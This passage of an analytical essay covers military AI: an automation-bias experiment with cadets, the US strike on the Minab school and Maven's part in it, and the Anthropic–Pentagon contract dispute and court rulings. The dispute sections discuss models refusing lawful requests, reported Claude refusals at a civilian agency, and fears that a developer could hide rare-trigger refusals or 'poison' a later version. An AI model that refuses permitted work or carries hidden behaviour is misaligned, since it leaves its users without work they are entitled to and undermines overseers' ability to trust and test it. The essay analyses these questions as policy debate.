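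The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, and concludes that it is far more common than automation bias and that West Point's training does not seem to reduce it. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the paper says it covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there would have been about 524 AI rounds in all. The paper counts 516.

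The AI was right in about half of those rounds (roughly 258), and the paper counts 229 of them as aversion because the cadet did not switch. Most of these cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly, so they had no reason to switch. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but it does not mention people who agreed with the algorithm from the start. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often officers would reject good advice.

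### How closely the survey resembles a targeting cell

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow have recently studied the attitudes of American cadets and soldiers, who tend to trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used. Such caution does not guarantee that an officer will catch the machine's errors, because even a cautious officer can approve a wrong target at the end of a long shift.

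In several ways the survey made it easier to resist bad advice than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box and its label along with the image. They also had no superior waiting for the next target. Other differences work the other way. A cell has experienced analysts, colleagues to consult and usually more than ten seconds. (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Lavender's operators having only seconds for each decision were probably wrong.)

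The AI in the survey was wrong half the time, while a fielded system should be wrong much less often. Fewer errors are better for civilians, but they also make reviewers less vigilant. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model improves from 10 per cent wrong recommendations to 2 per cent, but its reviewers go from catching 80 per cent of the errors to catching 20 per cent. The share of recommendations that are wrong and still get through would fall only from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent, even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

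The survey also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software raised no alarm. An army could test its staff for both by planting known mistakes among the day's recommendations and counting how many the staff missed, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. No army seems to have published such a test for targeting.

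### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

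The United States has not confirmed a death toll. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Earlier reports gave higher figures, such as at least 175 (Turse 2026, *Pentagon Report*). The prosecutor's breakdown is the most detailed, but it comes from the Iranian authorities.

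The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, and by early March a preliminary internal review had reached the same conclusion. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. By late September the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

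Investigators traced the error to outdated information. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. But Central Command worked out the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which cites the New York Times. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people reviewing the target apparently did not have this information, which could have saved the school.

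They also had less time than usual to finalise targets, because the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. If so, some warnings did reach people who could have stopped a strike. But Press TV is Iranian state television, and the claim needs better support.

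In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike on an Iranian school, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December there was no sign of the report's release. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but that requirement would not apply while the Pentagon says it is incomplete.

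In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target in Minab "went beyond negligence". SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that "reasonable grounds" means the evidence is credible enough to justify further investigation, so the finding is not a verdict. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights.

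### Did AI have a part in it?

Maven was part of the process that led to the strike, but nobody has published evidence that an AI system mistook the school for a military building.

| Possible role | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| An image model labelled the school a military site | None; the wrong classification was already in the database |
| Maven passed the wrong classification on | Officials say the site went into Maven as a Revolutionary Guards facility and came out as a recommended first-day target |
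| Staff relied on Maven to catch old information | Officials say some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence |
| A language model chose or ranked the school | None, although Maven included a language model at the time |
| Faster preparation left less chance to notice the error | Officials say Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes; that this mattered at Minab is an inference |

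In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Sources who took part in the investigation later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Both accounts can be true, because people had failed to correct the database and others then relied on software to catch the error.

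Klare also writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", which could suggest that AI first identified it as a target. According to Bloomberg, the site was already in the military's records, and Maven received it along with other potential targets. It is unclear how much Maven's algorithms contributed to the recommendation that followed.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for the data. It isn't clear why some staff expected Maven to check the data. If they did, they made an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

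The strike might well have happened without Maven, because staff working by hand would have started from the same wrong entry. But they would have spent longer on the list, and someone might have opened a recent satellite image and seen the football pitch. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, there is too little evidence to blame AI for the strike or to rule out that it played a part.

### The loss of civilian-protection staff

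After the 2021 drone strike on civilians in Kabul, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such mistakes and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. The teams map schools, clinics and homes around a target, estimate who is likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack.

Hegseth dismantled most of this. The Los Angeles Times reports that he cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon has shut down most of its civilian-protection work. Congress required the centre by law, so it may still formally exist.

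Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleep would have 86 seconds for each, while ten people would have about 14 minutes. In practice, reviewers would have started earlier and skipped targets far from civilians. Officials do not know whether a review would have saved the school. A review had a reasonable chance of doing so, because the school operated openly and finding schools near targets was part of the team's job.

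Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in 2026 that the command was focusing on reducing civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject. But the Pentagon relies on human judgment to catch the software's mistakes, and it has removed many of the people best placed to catch a mistake like the one at Minab.

### The case that AI makes strikes less harmful

The best argument for AI in targeting is that people make terrible mistakes without it. People made the misidentification in Kabul, and an outdated entry for Minab went uncorrected for years even though an analyst had seen that the site had changed. Comparing each of the war's 13,000 targets with recent images would take one person more than 4,300 hours, at 20 minutes per target. Software might do it overnight and repeat the check before each launch.

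Palantir has since added a function of this kind to Maven. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that should rule the target out, and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This is the most promising evidence that AI can protect civilians, but it comes from one anonymous source, who did not say how many anomalies it caught or whether any strike was cancelled.

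A check that can only remove targets is also safer than software that adds them, because it cannot put a school on the target list. It may still wrongly reject a real launcher, which could then fire, with serious consequences.

Supporters also argue that AI gives people more time to think. Cooper said in March that the tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If software prepares a target list in minutes, officers could spend the hours they save on checking it. Before the war with Iran, preparing the massive first attack that had been ordered seems to have used up much of that time. A different commander could use the same software to check each target more thoroughly.

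Claims that AI makes strikes more precise often conflate hitting the chosen point with choosing the right one. The Tomahawks that hit the school struck the point chosen for them, so a more accurate missile would have made no difference. Better target identification could have made a difference, as could software that recommended a smaller weapon when it detected people nearby.

No government has published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without AI support. According to Klare, the White House said in April that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military targets. That claim is false if the school was one of them, and a government cannot show that AI has reduced its mistakes if it does not count them.

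Maven's new check could also encourage staff to rely too heavily on the software, which is the habit it is meant to correct. Staff who wrongly expected the software to flag old information now have some reason to expect this, and may look less carefully at whatever it does not flag. The Pentagon could run the check on the old Minab entry and other targets it knows were wrong, then tell reviewers how many the check missed.

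## What happens when a safety-focused company supplies an army?

A company that knows where its model fails can try to keep an army from using it there, through either the contract or the model's training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and campaigns for AI safety, tried this with the Pentagon. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and the two sides have been in court since.

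### From classified networks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, with Judge Rita Lin setting out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security staff. Its usage policy let these staff analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

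Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's Romanian-language article *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera for this, and Claude's role is unclear. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, even after its talks with the company had collapsed.

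Those talks began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", much the same term as the "any lawful use" in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy. Under such a term, the supplier can't forbid any use that the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

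On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats do not fit together well, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

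Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two different laws. The next morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

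### The Pentagon's case

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. His best evidence is a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, he says, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If a base had four minutes before a salvo of missiles arrived, and its defences depended on a use that the contract might forbid, an officer could not spend those minutes finding someone in San Francisco with the authority to approve it. Commanders would therefore have to plan without Claude, even if Anthropic agreed every time.

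Anthropic denies that it wanted any such role. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, said under oath that it had offered a clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The clause would have addressed only part of the objection, because the two limits would still have ruled out some lawful uses.

The Pentagon's other argument is about refusals. Developers train a model like Claude to decline some requests, and nobody can inspect the finished model to list exactly which ones. A crew relying on a model to rank incoming drones could die if the model declined to answer. Michael warned that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during a war if it felt that the military had crossed the company's limits. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said the company might "manipulate the software" instead of just raising concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge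 blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

In November Michael made a broader version of the complaint to CNBC. According to Freedom Bunker, he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". By Lin's account, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and still refused only two uses, so Michael may have been describing earlier terms.

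### Anthropic's case

In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people before anyone noticed it. This limit still allowed officers to use Claude to help plan a strike that a person would approve.

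His main argument about surveillance was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. The bulk analysis of purchased records is one example. He also made the technical point that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst who asks for a foreign suspect's contacts might also receive profiles of the suspect's American cousins.

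One weakness of this case is that Lin's order cites no error rate for either use, so outsiders can't judge how far Claude falls short or what result would satisfy Anthropic. The company also told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That moral reason gives the Pentagon some grounds to doubt that better test results would change Anthropic's mind.

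Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the limits on these uses would have restricted it little. But the denial is narrower than it sounds. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone is involved, even though nobody approves the specific radar it attacks. And a programme that analyses purchased records may amount to mass surveillance without being illegal.

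### Two ways for a model to fail

The Pentagon worries that a model will refuse a lawful request, while Anthropic worries that it will carry out a request it should have refused or cannot handle. Both are concerns about reliability, and training that reduces one failure can easily increase the other.

Suppose military staff send a model 10,000 requests a day, 20 of which it should refuse. A cautious version refuses 19 of those 20, but also refuses about 100 legitimate requests, or 1 per cent. A more permissive version refuses only about 10 legitimate requests, or 0.1 per cent, but lets through 10 of the 20 it should refuse. Because bad requests are so rare, about five in six of the cautious version's refusals are mistakes, even though it handles 99 per cent of legitimate requests. An officer who saw only the refusals would think it performed much worse than it does.

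Which version is safer depends on the task. A wrongful refusal would delay an analyst who wants a report summarised by a minute or two, but in missile defence it could lead to deaths. If the model accepts a bad request, it might produce files on a million people. Nobody should build a missile defence system that stops working when a language model declines to answer. A crashed server or a cut cable would stop it too, so the commander needs a backup whichever company supplies the model.

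Refusals are also much easier to test for than wrong targets. The arithmetic is the same as for the radar-hunting drone, but testers can send a model 30,000 realistic requests without flying anything, and a refusal is easy to recognise. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test every new Claude model on prompts that imitate real uses before approving it.

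Such tests could miss a refusal that a developer had hidden by making it appear only in rare situations. At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued more broadly that AI models are too "staggeringly enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate, as Fortune (2026) reported. This argument supports Anthropic's position as much as the Pentagon's. If testers can't find out when a model will refuse, they will struggle even more to find out when it will choose the wrong target, and that is Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

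### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled on the first, which Hegseth had made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that openly arguing for a contract term is quite different.

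By then the Pentagon had dropped its first fear, that Anthropic might interfere in the middle of an operation. It did not dispute that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering.

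The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so. One obvious option was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The Pentagon's own rules also call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

Lin's other main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects speech from official punishment. She asked whether it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Michael's memo made that hard to believe, because he wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing provides some evidence on the other side. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened Anthropic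 with the designation if it refused the contract term, although Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject.

The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but it does not explain why the federal housing regulator also dropped Claude, or why Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for that order.

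Lin also doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine, because officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. This evidence is weaker, because an agency could sensibly use a distrusted company's model to look for bugs while keeping it away from weapons.

She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

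### Why the appeals court counted safety training as a risk

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported.

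| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish it for public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
| Did the missing procedural steps matter? | Yes | No, the errors were harmless |
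| Is the designation valid? | No | Yes |

The second law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", as part of this list, must also refer to something hostile. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed and held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training restrictions into it, whatever the motive.

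The majority then explained why those restrictions might endanger the military. Claude had refused requests from government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. Katsas inferred that Anthropic could train its own reading of the contract into a model. The department might then learn of the restriction only when a "critical defense system" failed "to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering. Mondaq notes that Anthropic's lack of access to an installed model made no difference, because the restriction would already be in the model when it was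 delivered.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is right as a general point about learned software, but it is equally true of every other frontier model.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. The refusals described in Lin's order happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident is relevant because Anthropic also trains Claude Gov, but the order describes no refusal by Claude Gov in a military operation.

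The two courts also differed on Anthropic's position on the overseas operation. The majority accepted evidence that Anthropic had said the operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin described an unnamed executive who questioned the use in a conversation with another supplier, but she found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

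Part of the difference is that the appeals judges asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Under that standard, a few refusals and one argument were enough to support the decision.

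Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. She believed Congress wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern is hard to dismiss because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority could answer that the secretary must still show a danger to operations, but he needs little evidence to do so.

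The ruling also gives companies that want military contracts a new reason to train their models to refuse less. In the invented example, the cautious model wrongly refuses 100 requests a day, and the majority's reasoning could make its developer a supply-chain risk. The permissive model carries out 10 requests that it should refuse, but it denies the department very little. This law gives companies no equally clear reason to make their models more careful, though other rules may, such as the testing that Trump ordered in June.

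### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to reconsider the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company made four arguments. It said that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. It also said that the decision conflicted with the court's earlier rulings on due process, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that American firms would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

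The government told the full court on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court's attention (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to predict from. By early December there was no sign of a decision.

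For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise contractors to treat the exclusion as in force. The exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced. An aircraft maker subject to it could not use Claude to write code for an Air Force contract, but could still use Claude in unrelated commercial work. According to Steptoe, as of 19 October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything that Anthropic refuses to do.

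Anthropic told the California court that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it still listed on Nasdaq in November. A company of that size can afford to refuse the Pentagon. A start-up that sells mainly to the military probably can't, so the threat of a designation may work best on firms that never challenge it in court.

### What the other suppliers accepted

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. The Pentagon had required Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude before putting it on GenAI.mil. The platform now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so all three have presumably accepted the term there. Hegseth's January strategy requires it in every new AI contract, so it should also apply to the agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced with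 eight companies in May.

A company can accept the term and still have some safeguards. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Such a layer is generally software that screens requests or answers separately from the model. Amodei called this one "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, and outsiders can't tell from his verdict how the layer works. The California order mentions no similar arrangement for Google or xAI, though they may well have one.

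The practical difference between these suppliers and Anthropic depends on what "lawful" covers. It covers many uses of bulk data, because the Defense Intelligence Agency does not think it needs a warrant for records it buys. For autonomous weapons, the main safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" might permit something one year that it did not permit the year before. A supplier could try to prevent this by writing the directive's present text into its contract.

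### Which limits would hold in practice?

Anthropic's own limits were weaker than the dispute might suggest, because they existed only in the contract. Lin found that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an intelligence unit had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it. Anthropic could then have sued or declined to supply the next model, but the installed one would have kept working.

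Contract limits also apply only to one supplier's product. After Anthropic refused, OpenAI took its place. One company's refusal may delay a use or make it more expensive, but it can't prevent it while a competitor with a similar model is willing to allow it.

Training a model to refuse can work even where nobody is monitoring its use, because the model itself declines. But a model that receives a list of names and phone records may have no way to tell whether the people are American or whether a judge has signed a warrant. It could obstruct a lawful search for a kidnapper and also help with an unlawful programme divided into harmless-looking requests. Suppliers have also had less reason to train models this way since September, because the D.C. Circuit has accepted trained refusals as grounds for exclusion.

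A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and Congress would have to vote to change it. It would also answer the Pentagon's best objection, because elected legislators would set the limit instead of a company. Bills now before Congress would write such limits into law. But government lawyers would interpret the statute in secret, at least at first, and people under surveillance can't easily challenge a programme they don't know about.

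Any of these limits would be stronger if an outsider could see how the department uses the models. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. Congress could require the department to keep such records for every model and open them to an independent inspector with the necessary clearance. The inspector could then look for forbidden uses and count how often a model refused a lawful order.

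## Does military competition justify less assurance?

An army that stops to test its software gives its rivals time to field theirs. American officials use this argument to justify shorter testing, and Ukraine's drone war is the best evidence for it. The argument is strong for cheap drones, because their crews can see when they miss, but it is weak for software that advises a government in a nuclear crisis.

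### The case for speed

In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth predicted that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He wants to give soldiers new software, collect their feedback within days and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He also ordered a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said the department now treated barriers in areas such as test and evaluation as "operational risks", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

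On this view, delay can endanger soldiers, just as a faulty weapon can. If an enemy's drones improve every month, troops who wait a year for a fully tested defence face a year of attacks without it. Trials also cannot reproduce everything an enemy will try, so some faults appear only in combat, and the first army to field a system will be the first to learn about them.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thinks few wars have changed how armies fight as much as the one in Ukraine. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) also describes his company, Perennial Autonomy, as a key player in AI on the Ukrainian front, so he profits if armies agree with him.

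### What Ukraine's drones show

Ukraine has tried rapid fielding on a huge scale. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of the first-person-view type, which a pilot steers through its camera. (The centre calls this a 900 per cent increase, but it is a 900-fold one.)

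A product can go from prototype to the front within weeks, according to an assessment quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the founder of Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed platform for defence technology, said in an interview relayed by Adevărul's *„Matematicienii războiului”* that drones made a year ago are no longer effective. Upgrades to older American weapons typically spend 12 to 18 months in testing, by DARPA's figure. A Ukrainian drone tested for that long would be obsolete before it was approved.

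AI helps drones most at the end of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. With the TFL-1 module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, a pilot picks the target and an onboard computer steers the last 500 metres. Dozens of military units already use the firm's drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The firm says the module makes a hit four times as likely (Defense One, 2026). Similarly, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote for CSIS that AI-guided systems can often do with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*.

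Other popular figures are weaker evidence about AI. Drones attacked 80 to 85 per cent of front-line targets by 2025, according to the KSE Institute (2025), but most of those drones had no AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) put the AI-guided share of Ukraine's drone purchases at 0.5 per cent before that year, and estimated that raising it to 50 per cent would multiply killing power at least twelvefold. If half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the total number of drones stayed the same, hits would rise only to between 2 and 2.5 times their old level, so most of the estimated gain would have to come from buying more drones.

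Ukraine also tests what it buys. In 2026 Brave1 and the defence ministry ran their first large trial of AI guidance against moving ground targets, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the target with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a company had to hit at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did. The trial was quick and may have kept out a bad product, but it is weak evidence of reliability. If a module hits with probability q, its chance of passing is 3q² − 2q³, so one that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing.

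Combat then supplies data for improving models. OBOZ.UA's *Украина объединит две оборонные платформы для перехвата дронов* reports that one Ukrainian platform holds more than five million labelled battlefield images. On another, more than 130 companies have built over 1,000 models for intercepting drones and other aerial targets. In November Ukraine announced that it was joining the two so that developers could train and check models on the combined data, which is also assurance work, carried out during the war.

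Russia learns quickly as well. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia tests changes to its long-range attack drones in combat and adopts the successful ones within weeks. According to The Strategist, Russia was also the first to make large-scale use of fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming cannot stop. Ukraine's advantages therefore tend to last only months, and it has to keep winning them back.

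Ukraine's experience is good evidence for fielding this kind of drone early. The pilot has already chosen the target, the crew can often see whether the drone hit it, and a miss may waste little more than the drone. Software that recommends people's homes as targets has none of these advantages. The published figures count hits but not attacks on civilians or friendly troops, so they cannot show how much harm early fielding has caused.

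### Unreliable software as a military weakness

Those who want more assurance can accept that states are in a race and still deny that carelessness helps an army win it. Special forces in Somalia disconnected an early Maven model, so they gained nothing from having it first. Soldiers who have switched a system off once may also be slow to trust a better version.

Software can also fail in many weapons at once. If 1,000 shells each have a 2 per cent chance of being duds, about 20 will fail, and gunners can allow for that. But if 1,000 drones run the same model, a decoy that fools one may fool them all. An enemy will look for such a decoy, and an army that didn't test its drones against decoys may discover the flaw during an attack.

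An army may also hit its own side. A drone that can continue its attack after jamming cuts its link is useful against an enemy that jams, but once the link is cut, the pilot cannot call off the attack on realising that the target vehicle is friendly.

Even the Trump administration accepts part of this argument. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, Trump's June memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract. Inkstick complains that Hegseth's January strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This criticism is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but he asked for no measure of error. He also ranks many AI projects by speed and impact, which gives their managers little reason to look for mistakes.

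### Language models in simulated crises

The worst failure would be a language model giving bad advice that helped turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Staff may use a model to assess an enemy or draft options, although no government proposes to let one decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

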